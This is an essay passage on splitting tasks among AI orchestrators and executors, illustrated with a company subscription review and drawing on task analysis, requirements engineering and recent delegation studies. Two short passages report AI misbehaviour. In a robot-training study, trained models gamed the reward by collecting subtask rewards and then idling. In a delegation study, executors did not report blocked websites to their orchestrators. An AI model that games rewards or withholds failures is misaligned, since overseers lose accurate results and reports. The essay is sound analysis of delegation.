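It makes more sense to divide the records subgoal than the cost conversion, even though the records subgoal almost never fails and the conversion goes wrong a hundred times as often. Someone will probably notice a strange total and redo the sum, but a failure in the records subgoal would cause a ruinous and probably permanent loss. A supervisor going by experience would probably divide the conversion instead, because people remember conversion errors.

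The orchestrator could divide the records subgoal into listing the records the company must keep, finding the tool that holds each one, and opening a copy stored elsewhere. If this reduces the combined chance of failure to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss falls to $200 and the orchestrator can stop dividing.

The weak point is the estimate of *p*. Annett accepts estimates where there is no data, but hardly any company has lost records often enough to tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 2,000, and here the decision depends on the difference. The product is also the same for a 1 in 500 chance of losing $400,000 as for a certain bill of $800. A company that could not survive the larger loss should set a much lower limit for that subgoal.

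The right level of detail also depends on who does the work. Annett notes that a training programme for complete novices may need far more detail than a study of how new equipment affects experienced operators. A weak executor may likewise need smaller parts than a strong one. Annett also criticises large organisations' habit of dividing every task into the same number of levels, which results in too much detail for some parts and too little for others.

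Annett and Duncan wrote the rule for analysts looking for sources of error, and dividing a task into smaller parts is only one way to prevent those errors. In the subscription review, it might be easier to forbid anyone to cancel a tool until someone has exported its data.

### How far two analysts agree

There is little direct evidence on whether two analysts would divide the same task in the same way. In *What price ergonomics?*, Stanton and Young trained eight people in ten common methods and compared their predictions with how 30 people used a radio-cassette machine. Hierarchical task analysis scored 0.226 for reliability and 0.188 for validity, compared with 0.916 and 0.769 for the keystroke-level model, another of the ten methods. Stanton and Young do not state whether reliability means agreement between analysts or one analyst getting the same result twice. Either way, 0.226 is low,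 but it applies to predictions about a device, not to the shape of the hierarchies.

Annett describes other studies that support this. When Patrick, Gregov and Halliday taught students the method and asked them to analyse painting a door or making a cup of tea, the students were particularly poor at constructing a hierarchy. Better training helped but did not remove the problems. Ainsworth and Marshall surveyed practitioners' work and found that only half of the studies specified a stopping rule. Annett concedes that direct evidence of reliability is scarce and suggests that the best evidence of the method's value may be its continued use. Continued use shows that practitioners find the method useful, but not that they would agree with one another.

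Analysts who work together often settle the level of detail by discussion. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, three researchers stopped dividing the task once they agreed the description was detailed enough, and two did much the same in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*. Discussion probably improves the result, but it leaves no record of how much the analysts disagreed at first.

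For an important task, it would be worth having two orchestrators divide it into subgoals separately and then compare the results. If only one includes a search for records, for example, either that one has added an assumption or the other has left out a requirement, and the person who set the task can say which.

### Whether to split at all

Some tasks are better left whole. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B split problems, solve the pieces and merge the answers. When the task was to join one letter from each word in a list, splitting began to help between 20 and 50 words if the prompt contained examples of the same task, and between 10 and 20 if it did not. On shorter lists, the model did well enough unaided that splitting and merging mostly added chances for error.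 The model is now old, and a stronger one would presumably manage longer lists before splitting helped.

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a task should be divided according to how its steps depend on one another. (Subagents are executors that a main agent starts.) The paper represents a completed run as a graph, with an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go clearly worse without the record of the earlier one. An arrow is a bridge if removing it would split the graph in two. A bridge is a good place to divide the work because only one step's output has to be passed on. Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut at a bridge never increases the total amount of earlier material the agents have to carry. The proof assumes that the whole run is known in advance, but a real orchestrator has to guess where the bridges will be.

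They compared a single agent with three existing delegation methods and their own method, SAIGE. SAIGE delegates only at predicted bridges and lets executors look up earlier results when they need them. The scores below are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo Bench (writing a software library from a specification) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
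| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The existing methods all did worse than the single agent on the two programming benchmarks, but most did better on the other two. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna. Yuan and colleagues found fewer bridges in the programming runs, where late steps often depend on much earlier ones. The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, so cutting at every bridge would give nearly four pieces. SAIGE did best with a limit of four agents. Its score fell from 71.8 to 64.0 with six agents, and to 63.2 with four agents and two further levels of delegation. The similarity between the number of pieces and the best agent limit suggests a link, but the team identified the bridges by interpreting completed runs, which leaves room for judgement.

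One failed run shows how a split can lose a dependency. The task was to build a version of the game *Doom* that runs on a simulated processor. The simulator's memory layout determined how the program had to be built, but the split left out that link, which this report calls an omission. One agent kept adjusting build settings that were not the problem, while another kept rebuilding and testing, and neither could get any further.

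The bridge criterion covers only what one step needs from another, so it misses R9, which also has to cross boundaries but is not the output of any step. An orchestrator could split the subscription review at every bridge and still forget to tell the executors not to cancel anything.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), a guide published in October, advises companies to consider moving routers, planners and specialist subagents back into the main agent. In Anthropic's comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed often produced better work than a team of subagents, and often did so faster and more cheaply. One company struggled to give customers a consistent experience with a dozen specialist subagents. Many companies had given each department its own subagent, so the split followed the organisation chart and had little to do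 with the task. A developer's account of its customers' systems is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but this one agrees with the finding by Ding and colleagues that closed-source models did worse when they delegated.

Anthropic would still use subagents when one agent's performance measurably drops because its context is too long, when several tasks can run in parallel with contexts that nobody needs afterwards, or when one agent struggles to choose the right tools or has conflicting instructions. Splitting a task because of conflicting instructions is risky. An agent that holds both R3 (the budget) and R6 (integrations) may notice when they conflict and ask which takes priority, but if two agents hold one each, both can meet their own requirement and leave the conflict to whoever combines the results.

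### How finely to split

In *STRUCTRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of subtasks when training a robot-control model on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. The model received a reward for completing the whole task and smaller rewards for subtasks. For storing leftovers, a coarse split rewarded only one subtask, getting the chicken into the bowl. A finer split had six, such as grasping the chicken and putting the bowl in the fridge. The finest had ten or eleven checkpoints for each of those six, including successively smaller distances between the gripper and the food. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each split.

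| Average subtasks per task | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 29 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (%) | 40.2 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 37.6 |

A few subtasks helped a lot, but with 52 the robot did worse than with none. Yin and colleagues ran two controls to find out why. In the first, they kept 14 subtasks but capped the total reward the robot could earn from them, and success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, more than halfway back to the peak. Too much subtask reward is a plausible cause of the drop, because 14 subtasks were together worth about twice as much as finishing the task. A subtask done at the pace of the human demonstrations earned 0.3 and the complete task earned 2.0, so five subtasks earned about 1.5 and 14 earned about 4.2. In some runs, robots collected the subtask rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. In the second control,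 they kept five subtasks but gave most of the rewards earlier in each movement, and success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%.

These results also count against an alternative to the 1967 rule, dividing a task until someone can verify every part, because a program could verify all 52 checkpoints. In their standard method, Yin and colleagues keep a subtask only if a program can check it and completing it shows progress towards the goal. "Approach the box" fails the first test because there is no clear point at which it is complete. "Open the gripper" is easy to check but fails the second, because a robot also opens its gripper when it drops things. The team relaxed these criteria to create the finest splits, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of using more subtasks from the effect of using a different kind.

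Enforcing the order of subtasks made little difference. The standard method does this by putting conditions on rewards, such as giving no reward for closing a lunch box before the food is in it. Adding these conditions raised success by only 1.3 points, about the size of the variation between evaluation runs, while the subtask rewards themselves had added about six. This does not show that conditions are unimportant in general, because the reward for finishing still required the food to be in the box. The subscription review has no such final check unless someone adds one.

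Splitting a task finely makes each part easier to judge. A person can check one vendor's usage report in a few minutes but can hardly check a recommendation on 200 tools by reading it. However, every hand-over is a chance to lose part of the goal, which favors coarser splits. If each level of a hierarchy passes on a requirement correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the requirement is lost 2% of the time over two levels. Over ten levels, the depth of the task that Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed, it is lost almost 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

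The stopping rule does not include this cost. Dividing the records subgoal reduced its expected loss from $800 to $200. But if a different executor does each of the three parts, and each hand-over has a 1 in 4,000 chance of dropping a type of record, the hand-overs add 3 × $400,000 / 4,000 = $300. The total of $500 is still lower than $800 but twice what the company accepts. One executor could instead do all three parts and show a reviewer the result of each. This would keep the checks and avoid the hand-overs.

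The number of parts to judge and the number of parts to hand out are separate choices. Yin and colleagues' robot did every task alone, so hand-overs did not cause its decline. Yuan and colleagues' results mostly concern dividing work among agents. Together, these findings support handing out a few large parts, split where little information has to pass between them, and checking the work at more points within them. The checks should mark real progress, and passing them should never count for more than meeting the goal.

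In the subscription review, collecting usage figures is easy to divide among agents, because one tool's figures rarely depend on another's. The comparison, the edge cases and the final recommendations should stay with one agent, since whether to cancel a tool depends on the total and on which other tools the company keeps. A reviewer can still ask that agent for its list of records before it recommends cancelling anything.

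## Testing whether the subgoals add up to the goal

The steps in a plan can fail to add up to the goal even when they are in a sensible order and every row of the trace matrix has a mark. An orchestrator can look for such gaps before any executor starts, when closing one only requires rewriting an instruction. The method comes from goal-oriented requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering in which engineers work out what a system must do from the purposes it serves.

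### Three conditions for a correct refinement

A refinement replaces a parent goal with a set of subgoals. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde calls a refinement correct if it meets three conditions. In the conditions below, G is the parent goal, SG₁ to SGₙ are the subgoals, and Dom is a list of stated facts about the domain, the part of the world the task concerns. The sign ⊨ means "entails", so whenever everything on its left is true, the statement on its right is true too. The sign ⊭ means "does not entail".

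| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊨ G | If every subgoal holds and the facts are as stated, the parent goal holds |
| Consistency | {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊭ false | The subgoals and the facts can all be true together |
| Minimality | {all subgoals except SGᵢ, Dom} ⊭ G, for each i | If any one subgoal is dropped, the rest are not enough |

Van Lamsweerde's main example is an ambulance service that must have a vehicle at the scene within 14 minutes of a reported incident. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* quotes a standard under which the service should mobilize an ambulance in less than 3 minutes and choose one that can arrive within 11. These two subgoals add up to 14 minutes, but the 3 minutes apply only to calls that someone has answered. If the 14 minutes start when the caller dials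 and nobody answers for two minutes, the ambulance can take 16 minutes to arrive even though both subgoals hold. The refinement needs a subgoal about answering calls, or a stated fact that staff answer immediately. It also needs the estimated driving times to be right.

Now suppose that the only free ambulance is 20 minutes away. Nobody can send one that is 11 minutes away, so the subgoals and the facts cannot all be true. The refinement still passes the completeness test, because it would fail only if an ambulance could be late while the subgoals and the facts were all true. In *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, Jureta (2015) similarly points out that without a consistency condition, every contradictory software specification would count as a solution.

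Minimality deserves less weight than the other two conditions. Checking for it exposes unnecessary work, such as asking vendors for quotes in the subscription review, which the trace matrix had already shown as an empty column. However, all three conditions are about what follows if the subgoals are met, and in practice some subgoals won't be. A second ambulance sent as a backup is superfluous by this definition, but it may save a life if the first one doesn't arrive.

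Completeness matters most for intent loss. Li and colleagues take it for granted in their debate protocol when they assume that people can easily verify the rule for combining sub-claims.

### From a specification to what people want

Zave and Jackson published a related test in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". It uses three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises. A requirement (R) expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. Domain knowledge (K) describes how the world is, whatever the machine does. A specification (S) describes behaviour that engineers can build directly. The central condition is K, S ⊢ R, which means that the requirements are provable from the domain knowledge and the specification together. Zave and Jackson also require a proof that K and S are consistent.

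Software engineers call such a proof a satisfaction argument. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives one for a car with an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the brake releases when the motor speeds up. The controller can observe the motor only through a sensor reading and move the brake only by sending it a signal. Its specification is therefore "if the reading is *up*, set the signal to *off*". To prove that this specification meets the requirement, the engineer must assume that the reading is *up* exactly when the motor speeds up, and that the signal is *off* exactly when the brake releases. Substituting these physical events for the reading and the signal turns the specification into the requirement.

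An executor's instructions are like the controller's specification because they can only refer to things the executor can see or change. In the subscription review, "record the logins shown on each administration page" is such an instruction. The requirement is that the company knows how much each tool is used (R5), and the argument that the instruction meets this requirement assumes that all use appears on the page as a login. Writing down that assumption lets someone who knows about service accounts object to it.

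A valid argument can still rest on a false assumption. Van Lamsweerde cites the braking logic of the Airbus A320, which may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. But a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning, and this may have caused a serious incident during a landing in the rain at Warsaw airport. Adding an assumption is the easiest way to make a refinement complete, but it is also an easy way to lose the goal. For example, assuming that the finance workbook lists every subscription would fill a gap in the argument for R1, but the workbook doesn't list them all.

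### Looking for a world where the goal fails

Proving that a refinement is complete takes expertise, and van Lamsweerde notes that a failed proof gives no real clue about what is missing. Looking for a counterexample is usually more informative. It asks whether the subgoals, the facts and the *failure* of the parent goal could all be true at once:

SG₁ ∧ … ∧ SGₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If such a situation is possible, the refinement is incomplete, and the details of the situation often suggest the missing subgoal. For goals in formal logic, a program called a SAT solver can search for such a situation. The user chooses the objects involved and the maximum length of the sequence of events, so a solver that finds nothing has ruled out only counterexamples within those limits.

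The same search works in ordinary language:

1. Write down the parent goal, the subgoals as the executors will receive them, and the facts that the split relies on.
2. Describe one situation in which all the subgoals hold. If that is impossible, the subgoals conflict with one another or with the facts.
3. Try to describe a situation in which all the subgoals hold and the parent goal fails. Executors in this situation do exactly what their instructions say and nothing more.
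4. If there is one, add or reword a subgoal, or add a domain assumption and have someone confirm that it is true.
5. Repeat until several serious attempts find nothing, then check whether any subgoal has become unnecessary.

Analysts can also compare a split with splits already proved correct. Darimont and van Lamsweerde published a catalogue of these, called refinement patterns, in 1996. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey, shows how one pattern exposes a gap. A train control system has the goal that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block. Two subgoals are obvious: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train that has a "go" signal eventually moves on. The pattern adds a third, that the train stays on its block until it reaches the next one. Without it, the train could leave the block some other way, such as by rolling backwards,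 before the signal changed. It might then never reach the next block, even though both obvious subgoals held.

### Two counterexamples from the subscription review

Ritchie and colleagues' first case concerns an annual contract that renews next week. In this example, which uses invented figures and dates, the review runs from Monday 1 June to Friday 12 June. One contract costs $24,000 a year and renews on Monday 8 June unless the company cancels by Friday 5 June. The executors find the contract, list its renewal date, collect its usage figures and convert its price to $2,000 a month. The comparison shows that hardly anyone uses the tool, and no edge case applies. On 12 June the finance director receives a well-supported recommendation to cancel. All eight steps have succeeded, but the contract renewed on 8 June and the company has paid for another year.

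The orchestrator could repair this by adding the assumption that no notice deadline falls before 12 June. Anyone can check that within minutes against the renewal dates and notice periods, and here it is false. The orchestrator could instead add a subgoal that the finance director receives a recommendation on each contract before its notice deadline. The plan achieved this by taking early contracts through the remaining steps first. Telling the executor to keep the yearly price would not be enough, because a yearly price doesn't include a date either.

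A second round of the search might find that the recommendation arrives at six in the evening on 5 June, after the finance director has gone home. The new subgoal and R4 as written are both met, but the contract still renews. The fault is now in the recorded requirement, which should have left enough time to act. The orchestrator can ask the director how many days are needed.

The other case is the cancelled tool that breaks an integration. Suppose the subscriptions cost $402,500 and the target is $400,000. The comparison marks for cancellation a $3,000 file converter that two people open each month, and cancelling it brings the total down to $399,500. The executor responsible for edge cases examines five unusual tools, and the converter is not among them. Nobody knew that the accounting program, which the company is keeping, receives its invoices through the converter. The program therefore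 stops receiving invoices, even though the review meets its budget target.

The person looking for counterexamples can find this gap without knowing about the invoices. They only need to see that a cancelled tool could support a retained one and that no subgoal rules this out. The missing subgoal is to find out which retained tools depend on each tool marked for cancellation, and to confirm that those retained tools will keep working.

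Restoring the converter means that $2,500 of savings has to come from elsewhere. If no other tool can go without breaking something, R3 (the budget) and R6 (integrations) cannot both be met. Van Lamsweerde uses the term divergence for goals that conflict only under some particular condition, called a boundary condition. Looking for these conditions when the task is split is worthwhile because the finance director can still decide which goal takes priority.

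### Subgoals that undo one another

Subgoals can also interfere with each other while executors are pursuing them. The classic example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in the early 1970s. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. An agent that moves one block at a time must build a tower with A on B and B on C. The natural subgoals are "A is on B" and "B is on C".

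| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" | Combining the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C, which is still on A | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B: first subgoal done | B back to the table: first subgoal undone | B onto C |
| 3 | A back to the table: first subgoal undone | C to the table | A onto B: tower complete |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B: tower complete | A back to the table: second subgoal undone | |
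| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B: tower complete | |

A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other has to undo its own work, whichever it begins with. In the shortest solution, the planner starts on "A on B" by clearing C away, completes "B on C", and then returns to put A on B. Modern planning programs solve this easily, so the puzzle now serves mainly as an illustration.

The counterexample search finds part of the problem, depending on how the subgoals treat time. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes goals to *achieve* a condition, which must become true at some point, from goals to *maintain* one, which must stay true. If the subgoals say only that A is on B at some point and B is on C at some point, an agent can satisfy both without ever building the tower, for example by stopping after the fourth move in the first column. Requiring both to be true at the end makes the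 subgoals add up to the goal. But it doesn't tell anyone how to get there, and an executor responsible only for "A on B" would still finish too early. The plan has to specify the order, or one executor has to handle both subgoals.

The subscription review could go wrong the same way with records. One executor exports the company's tax records from a tool marked for cancellation and saves them in an online storage service, which satisfies R8. Another then recommends cancelling that storage service because it duplicates a second one. Each did its part, but the copy disappears if the company follows the recommendations. "Someone has secured a copy" should read "when the cancellations take effect, a copy exists outside every cancelled tool".

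### Subgoals that are each achieved in the best way

Executors can also meet every subgoal, without any interference, and still produce a poor result. Dietterich explains why in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a paper about training an agent on a task that a programmer has divided into subtasks. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is recursively optimal if it handles each subtask as well as possible given how it handles the smaller subtasks below it. Such a policy can still fall short of hierarchical optimality, which requires earning the highest total reward possible within that division of the task.

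In Dietterich's example, a robot must get from the left room to a goal in the right room, and it loses one point for each move. The programmer defines two subtasks, leaving the left room and reaching the goal. The left room has two doors. The goal is two moves past the upper door and six past the lower one. Suppose the robot starts three moves from the lower door and five from the upper one (these two distances are invented).

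| | Lower door | Upper door |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to leave the room | 3 | 5 |
| Moves from there to the goal | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

The best way to leave the room is through the lower door, but going that way makes the whole route two moves longer. The second subtask can't make up for this, because the robot is already on the wrong side of the wall. The refinement is still complete in van Lamsweerde's sense, since completing both subtasks gets the robot to the goal, though by a longer route than necessary.

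The programmer can fix this by assigning a value to each exit. If the first subtask counts the lower door as −6 and the upper door as −2, the robot compares nine with seven and chooses correctly. But the programmer then needs to know what each exit is worth for the rest of the task, which is part of what the split was supposed to make unnecessary. Dean and Lin's 1995 method starts with guesses at these values and improves them until the policy is hierarchically optimal, but it has to solve the divided problem repeatedly and is not always faster than solving the undivided one. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another fix, which is to pass the relevant details of the wider task, such as the destination, to the subtask.

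Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because a subtask that ignores its context is easier to share and reuse. Giving each executor in an agent team a separate context involves a similar trade-off. In the subscription review, suppose marketing could use a $5,000 design tool, sales could use a $6,000 presentation tool, and an $8,000 package would serve both departments. Each department's executor would reject the package as too expensive, and the company would pay $11,000 instead of $8,000. Telling both executors that another department could share the cost is like assigning different values to the doors.

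The condition for ending a subtask also matters. In an example from Dietterich, the robot can move west as well, and the programmer defines the second subtask as complete when the robot reaches the goal *or leaves the right-hand room*. From most positions, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot steps back into the left room, completes the first subtask again by leaving it, and repeats this forever. The definition looks natural because it closely resembles the one for the left room. The counterexample search would expose this flaw immediately, because the robot can complete both subtasks without reaching the goal.

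### Can real goals be stated well enough?

The main objection is that entailment requires precise statements, and nobody can state a real goal completely. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a paper on misunderstandings about requirements, repeats an exchange that Zave and Jackson invented. An engineer writes a formula under which anyone enrolled in a course is a student. A colleague doubts that only students enrol in courses, and the engineer replies, "But that's what I mean by student!" The formula is precise, but the two still disagree about whom it covers. The word "underused" in the subscription review could easily have the same problem. Zave and Jackson's own test, as Jureta quotes it, requires someone to have checked *informally* that the requirements express everything the customer wants.

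Some goals, such as low cost and ease of use, also have no clear point at which they are met. Van Lamsweerde calls these soft goals. Engineers check whether the subgoals achieve a soft parent goal within acceptable limits, and label that goal satisfied, denied, conflicting or undetermined. Jureta adds that nobody can tell whether a specification is the best available without comparing it with others. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) describes a revised test that includes soft goals and preferences. The test also replaces ordinary entailment with a relation under which new information can overturn a conclusion and a contradiction does not make everything provable. This relation is probably closer to how people reason about early, untidy requirements, but it is harder to apply.

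The objection is strong against proofs of completeness but much weaker against the search for counterexamples. Van Lamsweerde accepts informal checks of whether requirements are enough for the goals, and reserves formal logic for the most critical parts of a system. The search only requires someone who can recognise a failure. The finance director may never have thought to mention that the company must keep its tax records, but would recognise a review that deleted them as a failure. Showing the director several imagined outcomes may therefore reveal wishes that no list of questions would.

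The informal search cannot show that nothing is missing. Five failed attempts to find a counterexample may mean that the refinement is complete or that the searcher overlooked a gap. An orchestrator that left out service accounts when it split the task will probably miss them again when it looks for counterexamples. It makes sense to give the search to a different model or, better, to someone who has run such a review before, and to show them the parent goal before the split.

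### Obstacles to single subgoals

The counterexample search covers only cases where every subgoal holds. Obstacle analysis is a way to find what could prevent a subgoal from holding. Van Lamsweerde and Letier explain that first drafts of goals are usually too ideal. For example, a journal might plan on reviewers returning their reports within four weeks, but a reviewer may have the wrong deadline in mind, the request may get lost, or the author's file may not open.

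An obstacle O to a goal G is a condition that, given the domain facts, makes the goal fail ({O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G) and that could occur ({O, Dom} ⊭ false). Analysts look for obstacles to the lowest-level subgoals, because it is easier to think of ways for a small goal to fail. They work backwards from the failure to its causes. An ambulance might arrive late because it broke down, got stuck in traffic or got lost. It gets lost if it is in an unfamiliar area *and* its satellite navigation fails. If one trip in ten goes to an unfamiliar area and navigation independently fails on one trip in fifty (both figures are invented), both happen on about one trip in 500.

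Another technique is to ask what must be true for the subgoal to hold, and then suppose it isn't. Van Lamsweerde applies this to the handbrake. The full argument depended on the motor speeding up only when the driver presses the accelerator, but it also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. On a hot day, the brake could therefore release when the driver doesn't intend to move off. One remedy is to make the controller ignore speed increases caused by the air conditioning, and another is to give the driver a button.

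One subgoal of the subscription review is for the company to know how much people and programs used each tool in the past 12 months. The obstacles below are invented.

| The subgoal needs | Obstacle | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Records that go back 12 months | The vendor deletes them after 90 days, so software for the annual tax return looks unused | Ask the team that uses the tool |
| Access to the administration page | Only a former employee had the password | Have the IT department restore access before the review starts |
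| Reports that arrive in time | Large exports take several days to prepare | Request every export on the first day |

Another of Van Lamsweerde and Letier's responses is to weaken the goal, for instance by accepting 90 days of records and marking those tools as uncertain. Whoever owns the requirement has to approve the weaker goal, because an executor that settles for 90 days without telling anyone has changed the requirement. Analysts stop when the remaining obstacles are unlikely enough or their consequences are acceptable, which is close to the 1967 rule for when to stop dividing a task.

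There is less evidence about how many failures obstacle analysis prevents. Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested their techniques on a real safety-critical system whose failures others had already described in print, so hindsight may have helped them. A set of obstacles is complete if the goal must hold when none of them occurs, but this too depends on which facts someone has written down. An orchestrator that lacks the information that vendors delete old records won't include that obstacle. Once someone discovers the 90-day limit and adds it to Dom, the original subgoal can no longer be met from the vendor's records alone. The orchestrator then has to repeat the counterexample search with the replacement subgoal.

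## Handing over each part with its purpose

Even when the subgoals together cover the whole goal, part of the goal can be lost when the orchestrator hands them to executors. An executor knows only what the orchestrator passes on, and the orchestrator sees only what the executor reports back.

### What an executor cannot recover

The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, limits how much of the goal an executor can work out for itself. Call the original goal G, the message that the executor receives M, and the work it produces W. Then:

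I(G; W) ≤ I(G; M)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The work cannot carry more information about the goal than the message did.

Suppose half of all finance directors want a count of use by programs and the other half care only about use by people. If the orchestrator writes "collect usage figures" in both cases, an executor with no other information will choose correctly half the time on average, however capable it is. One extra sentence in the instruction would remove the ambiguity.

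The inequality applies only if the goal influences the work solely through the message. Executors can often also read company documents, ask questions or draw on general knowledge about what directors tend to want, so M has to include all of that. A strong model may therefore guess the goal well. But general knowledge about typical companies may not help it guess R5, the requirement to count all use, because R5 came from an incident at this particular company.

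The limit concerns information about the goal, not length. R1 to R10 fit on half a page, so a short hand-over can include all ten and leave out nearly everything else the orchestrator has read.

### How small losses add up

A goal is often handed over several times. The finance director might brief an assistant, who instructs the orchestrator, which gives the data collection to a second agent, which instructs an executor. If each requirement has a 95% chance of being passed on at each of these four hand-overs, it has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of reaching the executor. Out of twenty requirements, about 16 reach the executor on average, and the chance that all twenty do is under 2% (0.95⁸⁰).

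The 81% assumes that a requirement's chance of surviving the next hand-over doesn't depend on how many it has already survived. In practice, one that has survived two hand-overs is probably fairly obvious and will survive the others too. The figure of under 2% also assumes that requirements get lost independently. If people either attach the whole list or forget it, the chance that all twenty arrive is 81%. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes.

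Removing hand-overs helps more than making each one slightly better. For all twenty requirements to survive four hand-overs even half the time, each requirement would need a 99.1% chance of surviving each hand-over. If the director sends the list straight to the executor, there is only one hand-over. At the original 95% survival rate, an average of 19 requirements arrive, and all twenty arrive 36% of the time. A program that copies the list word for word should lose even fewer.

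### The novel that became a song

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured what can be lost in a hand-over, using questions so simple that splitting them should do no harm. They asked for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Most prompts covered four or five separate facts. Some facts were old enough for the models to have learned them in training, but others were from 2025 or 2026, so the models had to look them up.

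A single agent searched the web itself. In the delegating set-ups, an orchestrator without web access sent questions to executors. The executors ran on the same model, started with an empty context and returned only a final answer. Forced delegation required the orchestrator to pass on every question, while optional delegation let it answer from memory. The table shows the average share of correct answers across four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3).

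| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

In 32 comparisons (four models, four datasets and two periods), forced delegation did worse than the single agent 21 times, better 10 times and equally well once. Optional delegation did worse 22 times and better 7 times. Many of the differences are small compared with the margin of error, so the averages are more informative than the counts. On average, delegation lowered scores only slightly on older facts, but by about ten percentage points on recent ones. A shortage of searches probably does not explain this, because the rules allowed the delegating set-ups more searches in total.

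One cause was that orchestrators added assumptions to the questions. The prompts listed titles without saying what kind of work they were, so a model had to work that out. Under forced delegation, 93% of the labels, such as "novel", that GPT-5 added to older titles were correct, but only 6% of those it added to recent titles were. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its executor to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The executor correctly answered 2015 for the song, so the goal was lost in the hand-over.

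A single agent can make the same wrong guess, but it can treat it as a guess and revise it when the search results contradict it. An executor receives the guess as if it were part of the task. When GPT-5 described the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* as a film, the novel appeared three times in its executor's search results. The executor still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer. Forbidding orchestrators to add anything would also do harm, since naming the author of *Sebring* helped an executor find the right book. It would be better for the orchestrator to label its additions as guesses so that the executor can overrule them.

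Information was also lost when executors reported back to the orchestrator. In one case, the orchestrator told an executor to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The executor did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. On items where a website refused access, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. Part of that gap may be because the set-ups ran into blocked pages on different items.

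Stojanovska and colleagues then instructed executors to report any page they could not open. With GPT-5, accuracy on recent growth rates under forced delegation rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the single agent's 0.89. With gpt-oss, it fell from 0.73 to 0.64. An instruction not to repeat searches had almost no effect. Evidently, telling the orchestrator that a page is blocked doesn't ensure that it responds usefully.

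Qwen was the exception, doing better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons, by up to 25 points on recent products. It was the weakest single agent on the tasks about books, growth rates and Nobel prizes. Short separate searches may therefore have helped it more than the hand-overs hurt it, but the experiment did not test this.

All four models were more than a year old when the study appeared in November 2026, and newer ones may write better instructions. But two newer closed-source models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse with delegation in the tests by Ding and colleagues. The questions in *Lost in Delegation* were independent of one another, which should have made delegation easier than in the subscription review, where the decision to keep one tool can depend on another.

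### What a statement of intent contains

Soldiers face situations that their orders don't cover. The nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke held that subordinates must understand the purpose of an order, so that they can pursue it even when conditions force them to depart from the instructions. For this reason, many Western armies now include a short statement of the commander's intent in their orders.

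The decision researcher Gary Klein identified seven components of such statements from 35 examples written during US Army exercises. Stewart (2009) lists them in *Mission Command*. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of each for the executor that collects usage figures for the subscription review.

| Component | For the usage figures |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the mission | The company wants to spend less without losing tools that people or programs rely on |
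| Desired outcome | The company knows how much people and programs used each tool in the past 12 months |
| Sequence of the plan | Request the slow exports on the first day, then collect the rest |
| Reason for the plan | Large exports can take several days |
| Key decisions | If a vendor keeps records for only 90 days, ask before settling for those |
| Anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) | A tool that other programs use every day appears as unused |
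| Constraints | Change no settings and contact no vendor |

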